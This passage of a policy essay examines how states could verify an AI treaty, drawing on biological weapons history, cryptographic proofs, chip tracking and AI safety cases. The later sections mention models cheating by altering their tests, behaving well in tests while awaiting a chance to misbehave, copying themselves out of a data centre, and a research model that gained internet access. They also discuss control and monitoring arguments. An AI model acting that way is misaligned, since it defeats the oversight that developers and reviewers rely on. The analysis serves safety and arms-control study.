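These cases fit the theory well, but secrecy was not always the real obstacle. Soviet leaders concluded that their own generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq also feared each admission would expose an earlier lie. Negotiators should therefore ask which secret an inspection would expose before they accept a refusal.

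AI training is a mixed case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. They expect the trade-off to be worst when the restricted activity is small, quick, similar to civilian work and close to other secrets. A frontier run is large and slow, but it resembles civilian work, and the evidence an inspector would need is often the secret itself. A missile sensor could also measure a physical difference. An inspector can measure a data centre's power use, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that no comparable method can detect an AI system's harmful effects before they occur.

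### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has no procedure for verifying compliance, but in 2001 its parties came close to adopting one. They had been negotiating a protocol since 1995, and that spring the chairman, Tibor Tóth, circulated a compromise text. It would have required each state to declare the sites most useful to a weapons programme, such as biodefence facilities, high-containment laboratories and certain production plants. Inspectors would have visited some of these sites at random, made further visits to clear up questions about declarations, and investigated suspected violations.

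According to Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, no state would have received more than seven random visits a year, each by at most four people for at most two days. Inspectors could not have taken samples on these visits, and the host would have controlled what they saw.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the United States would not support the draft biological weapons protocol, even with changes. In his speech, published in Washington File's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he complained that inspections would find too little and reveal too much.

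On the first point, Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and that the list kept changing. Almost any sizeable biological laboratory could switch to weapons work. American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not give useful, accurate or complete information.

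On the second, he said that a competitor could use a plant's capacity to estimate the size of its market and its likely profit, and the layout of its equipment to learn how it saved money. A company that covered its equipment to protect such secrets might look guilty. The United States also had the most to lose because it had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described.

The two complaints are consistent. If both are right, detecting cheating on such a treaty would require more access than a state can safely allow.

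Critics disputed both. Pearson and colleagues cited surveys that found 30 to 50 sites to declare in Canada, 40 in Italy and 50 across the five Nordic countries, because the text covered only the most relevant facilities. They noted that the US Food and Drug Administration made about 22,000 inspections a year, so a few more visits would hardly burden American industry. Other governments had reported eleven practice visits, which in their view showed minimal risk to secrets. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that chemical weapons inspections had not compromised sensitive information, and that he was confident of achieving the same protection in biology.

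In *Allergic Reaction*, written shortly before the rejection, Rosenberg added that American negotiators had insisted on loopholes for biodefence sites and then complained that the text did not cover relevant facilities. She argued that the protocol was meant to raise or settle suspicions, and that nobody had promised certainty. A state planning a weapon would like to hide the work in a commercial plant, but if it had to declare the plant and risk a visit, it would probably move the work to a secret site, which is harder to supply and run.

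The critics were more persuasive about business secrets, because other governments had run trials and the United States had reported none. The trials are weaker evidence about military secrets, because only two of the eleven took place at biodefence facilities and a friendly rehearsal can't show what a hostile intelligence service might learn. Mahley's argument about detection also had merit. Pearson and colleagues assumed 2,500 declared sites and random visits to 3.6 percent of them a year, so each site would have had a random visit about once every 28 years on average.

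The talks collapsed that summer. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that, according to an official, the United States was the only country at the final session that did not support the protocol. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, said that the Clinton administration would have embraced it. If she is right, the change of administration had as much to do with the failure as inspections did. But uncertainty from leadership transitions or unrest can also make arms control possible, according to the New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*.

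Violations of an AI agreement would be easier to detect than violations of the biological protocol, because frontier runs are few enough for reviewers to examine every one. Secrets would be harder to protect, however. As Rosenberg explains, the biological protocol covered what a facility could do, not exactly what it was doing. A justification for a training run would have to describe exactly what the developer was doing. A government that refused seven short visits a year under that protocol would probably also refuse to hand over its companies' training code.

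### Checking without seeing everything

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the United States and China could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that each can check. The paper, written by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, was published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November. It treats verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure as complementary. Roughly, a state can let trusted people look, supply a mathematical proof, or let equipment in the data centre do the checking.

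Under the managed access rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also have inspectors pick a set number of buildings at random instead of inspecting them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the compliance concern in another way.

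The experience that reassured Mahley in 2000 came from routine inspections, because no state had demanded a challenge inspection by then. The rules would also need to change for AI, because a chemical firm can log off its computers and still let inspectors examine the pipes and tanks, but inspectors at a data centre need to know what the computers are doing.

The MIRI draft relies on an agency with broad access to information that it would mostly keep confidential. Under Article IV, as published on the If Anyone Builds It website, the agency's staff would have supervised access to training data, and a log would record that access. The agency would share nothing about a declared run unless it decided that the run violated the treaty, in which case it would have to give all parties enough information to judge for themselves. Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a third-party monitor to avoid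 the trade-off, provided both sides trust it.

A log can show that an inspector opened a file, but not what she remembers of it. The draft protects data more strictly than code and saved models, which the agency itself may hold. Under the draft's low limits, these models would be fairly small. If the same rules applied to frontier runs, the agency would soon hold one of the most valuable collections of software in the world, and a thief could steal it by breaking into only one organisation. Inspections would be safer if inspectors examined code and models at the developer's site and took nothing away. In MIRI's later text, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run, so each rival would see the other's material directly.

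Governments could also publish redacted versions of their justifications. California's frontier AI law takes an approach that GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes as companies disclosing evidence about risks while public bodies verify their claims. A company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. This can work within one country, where an authority can check the company's claims. Between states, a redacted justification would inform the public and smaller countries, but a rival would probably assume the worst about the missing text, so someone the rival trusts would still have to read the original.

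**Proof** would let a state answer a question about its files without showing them to anyone. The procedure might work like this:

1. The state gives the other side a hash of its training data, so that it cannot change the data later without being noticed.
2. The two sides agree on a program that tests for one thing, such as whether the data contain any item from a list of forbidden material.
3. The state runs the program and produces a cryptographic proof that it ran this program on this data.
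4. The other side checks the proof and learns only the answer.

Lawfare presents such methods as a way for the United States and China to verify an AI treaty without giving up their secrets. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong likewise writes that modern cryptography can prove that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data.

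A zero-knowledge proof can answer a question about hashed training data without revealing anything else about the data, but a search for forbidden items will miss items that the developer has disguised. A separate check must show that the run used the hashed data. Zero-knowledge proofs also take far more computation than the calculations they cover, which makes it hard to prove anything about a whole frontier run. A rival could learn more by combining answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2^20), so a treaty would have to limit how many questions a rival could ask.

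Infrastructure could prevent much of that exposure. Both sides could inspect a sealed data centre, bring in the code and data, run an agreed test, let out only the result and erase the rest. But Chinese and American officials may each suspect a back door in chips designed by the other country. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* tries to remove the need for trusted chips by using network taps and controlling how information moves. A compromised chip can do little harm if it cannot send anything out unnoticed. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims to check, and that they withhold weights, data and test questions.

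None of this is ready for a treaty. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the methods still needed significant research and stress-testing, and Shih and colleagues also call for more research and testing. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the centres reopen. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that law, commerce and sovereignty may set limits before the technology does. The protocol's failure supports their warning, because the United States rejected visits that needed no new technology.

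### Why a purpose reveals more than a quantity

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) distinguishes checks on where chips are, who uses them and what they are used for. Each check tends to expose more than the one before.

Suppose a navy declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP. A rival learns that the navy can use a few thousand chips for some months, which it may already have guessed. If the navy adds that the model will find submarines in sonar recordings, the rival knows to spend more on quieter engines. If the navy then justifies this purpose with recordings and test results, the rival also learns what the navy's underwater microphones can pick up and which submarines the model misses.

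A navy training a model to detect submarines could describe the purpose as "maritime security" and reveal much less, but reviewers would then have almost nothing to test. Cryptography doesn't solve this problem, because a rival that learns only whether the model detects submarines has still learned the secret.

Military runs might be exempted from justification because military work produces the most damaging disclosures and governments may refuse to sign without an exemption. But a state could then call any run military. Mahley described this dilemma for biodefence in 2001. He said exclusions would let a cheater conceal significant work at sites it legitimately left undeclared, while declarations broad enough to cover all biodefence would put American secrets at unbearable risk.

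An exemption for military work could leave a very large amount of computing power outside the agreement. If a state owned 5 million H100-class chips and exempted 5 percent of them, the 250,000 exempt chips could perform almost 8 × 10^26 operations in ninety days, more than Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. The MIRI draft does not list military work among its possible exceptions, although the agency could add other activities.

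A narrower exemption would let a state withhold the purpose of a military training run, but not its size. The state would declare the chips used and the total FLOP, and runs above a fixed ceiling would not qualify. Inspectors would have to add up all the computing used to train a model, including later rounds, because a state could otherwise exceed the ceiling in stages. Rivals would still learn roughly how much computing the armed forces used for training.

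Like any fixed limit, the ceiling would protect better against losing control of very capable systems than against cyberattacks or new pathogens. A military laboratory could build a tool for either purpose with a training run far below the ceiling, and would not have to explain why because of the exemption.

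## Would closed states gain by declaring falsely?

A government that meant to cheat could invent a purpose for its training runs, so it would not need an exemption for military work. Suppose two rivals had both promised to justify their large runs. The honest state would give its rival real training data and test results to learn from, and would give up any run it could not justify. The other would file a believable account of a medical model and train whatever it liked at a secret site. The cheating state would keep its own secrets, learn some of its rival's and gain a reputation for good conduct, while the honest state would be worse off than if it had never signed.

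The objection applies mainly to closed states, where the press, courts, legislature and whistleblowers are unlikely to expose secret government work. The Soviet Union, for example, signed a treaty with a purpose test and secretly built the weapons the treaty banned.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research and production facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some facilities belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose cover story would have served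 well as a peaceful justification.

In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. A military biological facility stood just upwind of the neighbourhood where people fell ill. Soviet officials blamed infected meat sold without the usual inspection, while the United States and Britain alleged a leak from the facility. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019) explains that nobody asked the UN Security Council to investigate, probably because the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation. The two superpowers discussed the outbreak privately and settled very little.

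The Soviet account became more detailed with time. In 1988 the scientist Pyotr Burgasov brought autopsy records and photographs to the United States, which persuaded many Western scientists that bad meat was to blame, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*. But the same records showed that the victims' lungs had swollen, which suggested they had inhaled the bacteria, and that most victims were adult men, which is odd if whole families had eaten the meat.

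By then the Soviet Union was filing annual declarations. The parties to the convention had agreed in 1986 to exchange information on matters such as high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks, partly because of the suspicions about Sverdlovsk. A United Nations paper gives 15 October 1987 as the deadline for the first exchange. The Soviet Union took part from the start while continuing its weapons programme. The forms had no question about offensive programmes until the parties added one in 1991, so before then a state could conceal such a programme largely by leaving it out.

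The secret came out in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman 2010) published Kremlin documents that record how officials responded. In December they decided to keep saying that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had a natural cause. In January the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that the accident was under investigation. Defence minister Dmitri Yazov objected that any exchange of information would contradict earlier Soviet denials, and the foreign ministry withdrew the idea. British and American experts visited some sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than they had arrived. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when American and British leaders or officials unsuccessfully pressed Moscow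 to end the programme.

Russia admitted the violation in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Deputy Foreign Minister Grigory Berdennikov said that banned activities had continued from 1946 until March 1992, according to The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban*. Russia's declaration that year also acknowledged past non-compliance. In September, Russia agreed with the United States and Britain on visits to military biological facilities, but Leitenberg reports that Russian negotiators dragged out talks on the visits until the talks ended in 1996. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that senior officials under Vladimir Putin went back to calling the Soviet programme purely defensive.

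This history shows that a closed state can break a treaty on an enormous scale. About eighteen years passed between the decision to expand the programme and Pasechnik's defection. The case is weaker evidence against a duty to justify, because the Soviet Union was never under such a duty. The United States accused it in 1984 of maintaining an offensive programme, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, but the treaty did not oblige Soviet officials to answer with evidence or let inspectors in.

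### What open states left out

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed secret American research on biological weapons. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) reported that the research mimicked the main steps a state or terrorist would take to build an arsenal, and that officials described it as a way to understand the threat. The Pentagon had built a small production plant in Nevada from commercially available parts and run it with harmless substitutes for germs. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet-designed bomb, without a fuse. The Pentagon also planned to make a modified strain of anthrax to test its vaccine.

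The United States appears not to have declared this work. Miller and her colleagues wrote that nobody had previously disclosed the projects. The American Prospect's *Sidebar to "The Invisible Enemy"* quotes Raymond Zilinskas, the weapons specialist who later wrote the Soviet history above, as saying that the convention allowed such research if a state did it openly and reported it in its annual declarations, "neither of which was done". The anthrax project is a partial exception, because it was still a plan and each declaration covers the previous calendar year.

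American officials said the work was defensive and complied with the treaty. In *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, Brugger reports that a Pentagon spokeswoman cited consultations between agencies, legal reviews and briefings to Congress. These were real checks, but only Americans carried them out. Rosenberg, who had defended the verification protocol, thought the treaty permitted the two Pentagon projects but not the CIA's bomb. A former general counsel of the US arms control agency called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation".

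A Chinese official could draw the same lesson from this episode that Americans draw from Sverdlovsk. The United States had rejected inspections six weeks before the story appeared, and other governments learned about the projects from a newspaper. A European official told Brugger that Washington would have been the first to accuse another country if it had seen such work there. Earlier, after President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, the FBI and the US Army had used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union, falsely, that a secret American programme continued. They stopped by mid-1971. Leitenberg concludes that the deception did not influence the Soviet decision to break the treaty, but a foreign reviewer of American declarations would have good reason to remember it.

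A state's honesty about one kind of weapon does not show that it will be honest about another. South Africa's uranium records satisfied nuclear inspectors, but ISS's *Biological Weapons Convention* (2014) points out that the country did not declare its past offensive biological work. Its own Truth and Reconciliation Commission examined that programme in the late 1990s.

These governments were not much more candid than the Soviet one, although the American projects were far smaller and may have been legal. Openness mainly made it more likely that someone else would reveal what the governments had left out. It is hard to say how much more likely, because nobody can count the projects that never leaked.

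### When cheating pays

Let *G* be what a state gains from a secret training run if nobody finds out, *L* what it loses if caught, and *q* the chance of detection. On average, cheating brings

(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*,

which is positive when *q* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). With the gain of 10 and loss of 40 from the earlier example of challenge inspections, that line is 20 percent.

The two main ways to expose a hidden run are technical means, such as satellites and chip records, and insiders who talk. In the table, technical means work equally well against both states, but insiders in the open state are six times as likely to expose the run as those in the closed state. The combined chance of exposure assumes that the two routes are independent.

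| | Open state | Closed state |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure by technical means | 10% | 10% |
| Exposure by a person | 30% | 5% |
| Combined chance of detection | 37% | 14.5% |
| Average result of cheating | −8.5 | +2.75 |

The open state complies and the closed one cheats, although both face the same rule, penalty and satellites. These figures are invented, but they show why the objection is serious even if the two governments are equally dishonest. One remedy would be better detection, since the closed state would no longer gain from cheating if technical means had a 16 percent chance of exposing the run instead of 10.

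The result depends just as much on what a state stands to gain or lose. The penalty can be light, as it was for the Soviet Union, which faced mainly private protests for two years after Pasechnik's defection. If the loss were 5 units instead of 40, a state would gain by cheating unless the chance of detection was at least 67 percent, and the open state in the table would cheat too. A government that expected a secret model to give it a decisive lead might put the gain at 100. That would raise the threshold to 71 percent even with the original penalty, so better inspectors alone could hardly deter such a government.

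### Does a detailed lie help the inspectors?

A full justification gives reviewers more to check than a bare statement of purpose, and if it is false, it might contradict itself or other evidence. After the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, Soviet officials had to supply medical detail to make their story about tainted meat credible, but the autopsy details pointed to inhaled anthrax.

Suppose a false file contains several claims that reviewers can check independently, each with a 3 percent chance of exposing the lie. Ten such claims would raise the closed state's chance of being caught from 14.5 to 37 percent, the same as the open state's. Two would raise it only to 19.6 percent, and the closed state would still gain slightly from cheating. A careful government would therefore make few false claims. It could describe a training run accurately and lie only about what it meant to do with the model.

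Detail can also make a false declaration more convincing. Burgasov's records convinced many scientists before other evidence overturned his account, so a well-documented false file might protect a state better than a vague one for several years. That would be long enough in a dispute about a twelve-week training run. Reviewers would have to compare each file with chip records and intelligence as it arrived. Declarations under the biological treaty have not had this scrutiny. *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* (2024) lists low participation, doubts about accuracy and little analysis among their problems.

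A duty to justify would have a second advantage if the treaty made a false or missing declaration a violation in itself. The biological treaty's annual declarations are only politically binding, and an accuser still has to show that hidden work had no peaceful purpose. An AI agreement could remove that requirement. Suppose rivals had a 25 percent chance of finding a secret training site but, once they found it, could prove a forbidden purpose only half the time. The chance of a proven violation would be 12.5 percent. If concealing the site were itself a violation, the chance would be 25 percent, above the 20 percent threshold in the example.

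The American projects would then have been easy to judge, because the only question would have been whether the United States had reported them, not whether a bomb without a fuse was a weapon. The Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2001) argued that such information would generally reassure other states if governments declared it routinely, but could do harm if it leaked. The rule would still have to distinguish an unreported data centre from a clerical mistake. Otherwise it would hurt open states most, because journalists and rivals would find more of their mistakes.

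Questions can also start arguments inside a closed government. In January 1990, the Soviet foreign ministry wanted to reveal a little more, but the defence ministry stopped it. A legal duty to answer would have strengthened the foreign ministry's case, though the documents give no reason to think it would have won.

### Finding hidden chips

Because a large training run needs so many scarce chips, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips instead of trying to find secret data centres. Inspectors would use declarations and visits to locate existing chips, and would track new ones from the factory. They could start at once by counting chips and installing cameras. Later, they might check chips' locations remotely. Servers at known places would send each chip a signal and time its reply, and the delay would limit how far away the chip could be. But an operator who extracted a chip's secret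 key could have another device answer in its place.

Chips sold before counting began are an obvious gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) cites estimates that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million units of its two main AI chips by the end of March 2026. Smuggling could add to the total. Epoch AI, where Cottier and Bye work, calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory AI chips need) as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. That output would leave China far behind the United States, but it would still be many more chips than a single hidden run requires.

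Analysts can estimate the computing capacity of a large data centre from satellite images. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, estimated how much heat they could remove, and worked out how much power the computers could draw. Coloured smears in the images showed that the cooling fans were turning. They combined the power estimate with estimates of Huawei's chip sales, and estimated that the site has the computing performance of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world by this measure.

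The estimate is impressive but too imprecise to audit the site. Its 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. As calculated earlier, a ninety-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000, so the interval spans more than three such runs would need at once. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also reports that one building was not yet fully working in a picture from 5 March but was operational in one from 12 May. Outsiders cannot tell when in those ten weeks it started. Governments have better satellites and more frequent pictures, so they could probably date it more closely.

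The largest sites are easy to spot by their electricity demand. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the biggest draws about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, the hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 67 megawatts, which is noticeable but not unusual for heavy industry. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, would need less than one megawatt and would not stand out in an industrial town.

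A state could also scatter a run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that centres with only about 5,000 chips each might be enough. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a supplier's blog post, describes a Chinese network that links 40 cities and supposedly achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre, but this does not establish that anyone has trained a frontier model on it. Scattering makes each site harder to see from space, but more people have to keep the secret. If seven sites each had an independent 3 percent chance of exposure, the chance of at least one being exposed would be 19 percent.

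### Whose secrets leak?

State media publicize some commercial AI projects in China, and others leak. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) promotes a campus planned to reach 2 gigawatts. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) relies on unnamed people familiar with the project. But officials have little reason to punish leaks that make Chinese industry look strong, so these examples reveal little about how well China would keep a forbidden military run secret.

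Outsiders know less about Chinese computing than about American computing. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) have mapped more than 1,000 facilities, but they note in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which draws on Epoch AI's data, includes only three Chinese sites among its 86 and attributes the low number to the limits of open sources.

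Chinese negotiators would have as much reason to demand accurate chip accounts from the United States as American negotiators have to demand them from China, because individual American sites have more spare capacity for hiding a run. The hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take up about 40 percent of Horinger's capacity for ninety days, and staff, customers and engineers might well notice. It would take up less than 3 percent of Colossus 2. Satellite pictures of American data centres are plentiful, but they don't show which model a small fraction of the chips is training. China's total stock is also large enough to hide a run, since the same run would need under 5 percent of the newer Huawei chips that Cottier and Bye count as sold.

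A rival government can't rely on the press to uncover a classified American programme in time, although an American negotiator might reasonably argue that someone would talk. The 2001 projects had been under way for several years before reporters described them.

Insiders may be less useful for exposing AI programmes than they were for biological weapons, mainly because they have less time to come forward. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that someone exposes a programme, the chance is about 60 percent over eighteen years, but only 1.3 percent over a ninety-day training run. The chance is higher if the state has to build a data centre first. Epoch AI finds that buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of construction to full operation. Adding those two years to the training run would raise the chance to 11 percent. Someone may also talk after the run, when the state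 can still be punished but the model has already been trained.

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well against many kinds of violation. In a closed state, witnesses would need a safe way to leave the country with their families, and inspectors would need the right to interview people without officials present. Whistleblowing and interviews may become less useful as AI systems take over engineers' work, because fewer people would know what a training run was for. Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing AI systems to refuse to help violate international agreements, which they think is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of work but perhaps extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A government that planned to cheat would also have a strong reason to remove the refusal.

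### Is the problem peculiar to justification?

Most of this objection applies to any agreement that relies on declarations. A state that trains at a secret site can break a fixed limit of 10^25 FLOP the same way it would break a duty to justify training, by declaring neither the chips nor the run. Challenge inspections don't remove the difficulty, because someone must first suspect the site. Under any of these rules, the remedy is to find the chips and determine what they were used for.

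Two parts of the objection do apply specifically to justification. First, a duty to justify gives a state the opportunity to declare a genuine run but lie about its purpose, which a rule that ignores purpose would not. That lie is the hardest to catch because almost everything else in the file can be true. Second, the duty increases the disadvantage of being honest, because an honest state must reveal more than the size of its run, and the closed state gets that information whether or not it cheats.

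Voluntary openness worsens the imbalance because the states most likely to offer it are those that need it least. In 2016 Germany let 20 international experts examine a military biological institute in Munich, and they reported that its work was peaceful. UNIDIR values such exercises but doubts that they can build confidence among all the treaty's parties. Russia's military laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

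An AI agreement could limit the imbalance by controlling the order of disclosure. The parties would first account for their chips, then disclose the data and purpose of their training runs, with each side revealing a few runs at a time. A state that refused the first stage would learn little from its rivals. This order would prevent the simplest fraud, in which a state submits a harmless run for review and uses unreported chips for another. It would not stop a government from lying about what it planned to do with a declared model.

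## Safety cases as the form a justification could take

Many writers on AI policy would ask developers to show that a system is safe, whatever it is for. This is partly because reviewers can inspect a data centre's security and a model's test results now, but not what a government will want to do with the model later.

Their more basic reason is that a run with a harmless aim can produce a dangerous model. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns a high score, whether or not the developer intended it. A model that practises repairing hospital software may become good at finding flaws in any software. It may also learn to cheat, for example by altering the test it is supposed to pass. The developer's truthful account of the run's purpose might reveal neither problem.

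In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Knowing exactly what the model was for would not have warned a foreign government of this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, considers this a general problem. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them.

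### Claim, argument, evidence and setting

A safety case for a training run might begin with the claim that the model cannot send a copy of itself out of the data centre during the next twelve weeks. The argument is that this would be true if, for instance, the building had no outside connection and guards searched everyone who left. The evidence might include an inspection of the wiring and a record of failed attempts to break out. The case holds only in a specific setting, which includes the building, the software and the staff. If the operator connects a new cable, the case no longer applies.

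Safety engineers used safety cases long before AI developers did. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) count six British industries that use them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case in terms of whether a system is safe to deploy, which would leave out training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covers whether a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counts training and fine-tuning as development.

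Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could write a case for an advanced AI system. They mainly have deployment in mind, but say developers could adapt the method to decisions about whether to continue training. It has six steps:

1. Describe the whole system, including the people and software around the model, and what the developer proposes to do with it.
2. Turn "no catastrophe" into a list of specific unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's parameters leaving the server.
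3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders cannot steal the parameters.
4. Divide the system into parts small enough to analyse, such as one model and the program that screens its output.
5. Show that each part is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Show the same for the parts acting together.

The developer can draw the safety case as a flow chart of claims and can also attach a probability to each claim. Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe over a fixed period as an example of an acceptable risk. The system would need a new assessment when that period ended.

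Much depends on what the developer counts as part of the system. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers usually draw a boundary around the things the designer controls. Too narrow a boundary leaves out risks for which the designer is responsible, while too wide a boundary makes the designer answer for things it can't control. For instance, a government that left its network contractor outside the boundary could write a flawless case about the computers and miss the most likely escape route.

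### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could make into four kinds.

An **inability** argument holds that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. Testers work out how someone could use the model to do serious harm, then design simpler tasks that the model would have to manage first. If the model fails these tasks even after being trained on them, it probably can't do the harder tasks that serious harm would require. The argument depends on the testers anticipating the strategies a real attacker would use and drawing out the model's full ability.

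In a **control** argument, the developer accepts that the model might be able to cause a catastrophe if left alone, and relies on restrictions such as isolation and monitoring to prevent it. The developer assumes that the model or a user will try the best strategy available, and tries to show that this strategy would fail.

A **trustworthiness** argument applies to a model that could do great harm but reliably behaves as intended. This is hard to show because developers have to infer the model's future behaviour from tests. Suppose a model misbehaves catastrophically in one task out of 100,000. Ten thousand tests would miss the fault about 90 percent of the time, but ten million tasks once the model was in use would produce about a hundred failures. A model might also behave well in tests because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues think ruling this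 out will probably require fundamental research advances.

**Deference** means relying on AI advisers to assess whether the system is safe, once it has become too complicated for people to assess. The developer must first show that the advisers are trustworthy. This would be harder between states, because American officials would be unlikely to trust a Chinese model's assessment, and Chinese officials would be unlikely to trust an American model's.

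Clymer and colleagues expect developers to work through these arguments in roughly this order as models become more powerful. They rated sixteen example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three. The best relied on monitoring, making a model reason in a form people can follow, and trying out safety methods on test systems. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, which weakens at least the arguments that depend on monitoring.

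### A case for a twelve-week run

Suppose a state proposes twelve weeks of reinforcement learning to make a model better at materials research. It claims that the run will not cause a catastrophe before it ends, and supports this with three subclaims.

| Subclaim | Evidence | What a reviewer would attack |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot act outside the data centre | No outside connection; testers failed to break out in 20 attempts | Twenty attempts are few, and the model may be more skilled by week twelve than the testers |
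| The model will not become able to help make chemical weapons without the developer noticing in time | Forecasts from smaller runs; a test every two weeks | Ability may rise faster than forecast, and the tests may not draw all of it out |
| Nobody can steal a saved copy | Access records; a security company's report | A foreign intelligence service has more time and money than the company had |

If the state gives each of the three subclaims a probability of 95 percent, and they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent. Someone who read three chapters, each ending at 95 percent, might not notice how much lower the combined probability is. To reach the 99 percent standard from the earlier example of unequal harms, each subclaim would need a probability of about 99.7 percent.

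The remaining 14 percent is the chance that at least one of the three claims is false, which might not lead to a catastrophe. For example, a thief might steal a copy of the model and do little with it. If one such failure in twenty led to a catastrophe, the risk would be about 0.7 percent. But the one-in-twenty figure is a fourth claim, and a reviewer would ask for evidence of that too.

A reviewer would also ask how the state arrived at 95 percent. Even if the 20 break-out attempts were a fair sample of what the model might try, their failure would show with 95 percent confidence only that an attempt succeeds less than about 14 percent of the time. Bringing that figure below 5 percent would take 59 failures in a row, and even then the model might have many chances. So most of the confidence would have to come from the design of the building, with the tests as a check on it.

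Whether the three subclaims are independent makes little difference to this total. Because all three have to be true, it lies between 85 and 95 percent however they are related. Independence matters far more when a developer argues that several barriers would all have to fail before harm occurred. Three barriers that each fail 5 percent of the time would all fail together about once in 8,000 if they were independent. If there is also a 1 percent chance that the model is skilled enough to defeat all three, the risk rises to just over 1 percent, about 80 times as high. Reviewers should look for anything the barriers share, such as a piece of software or a contractor.

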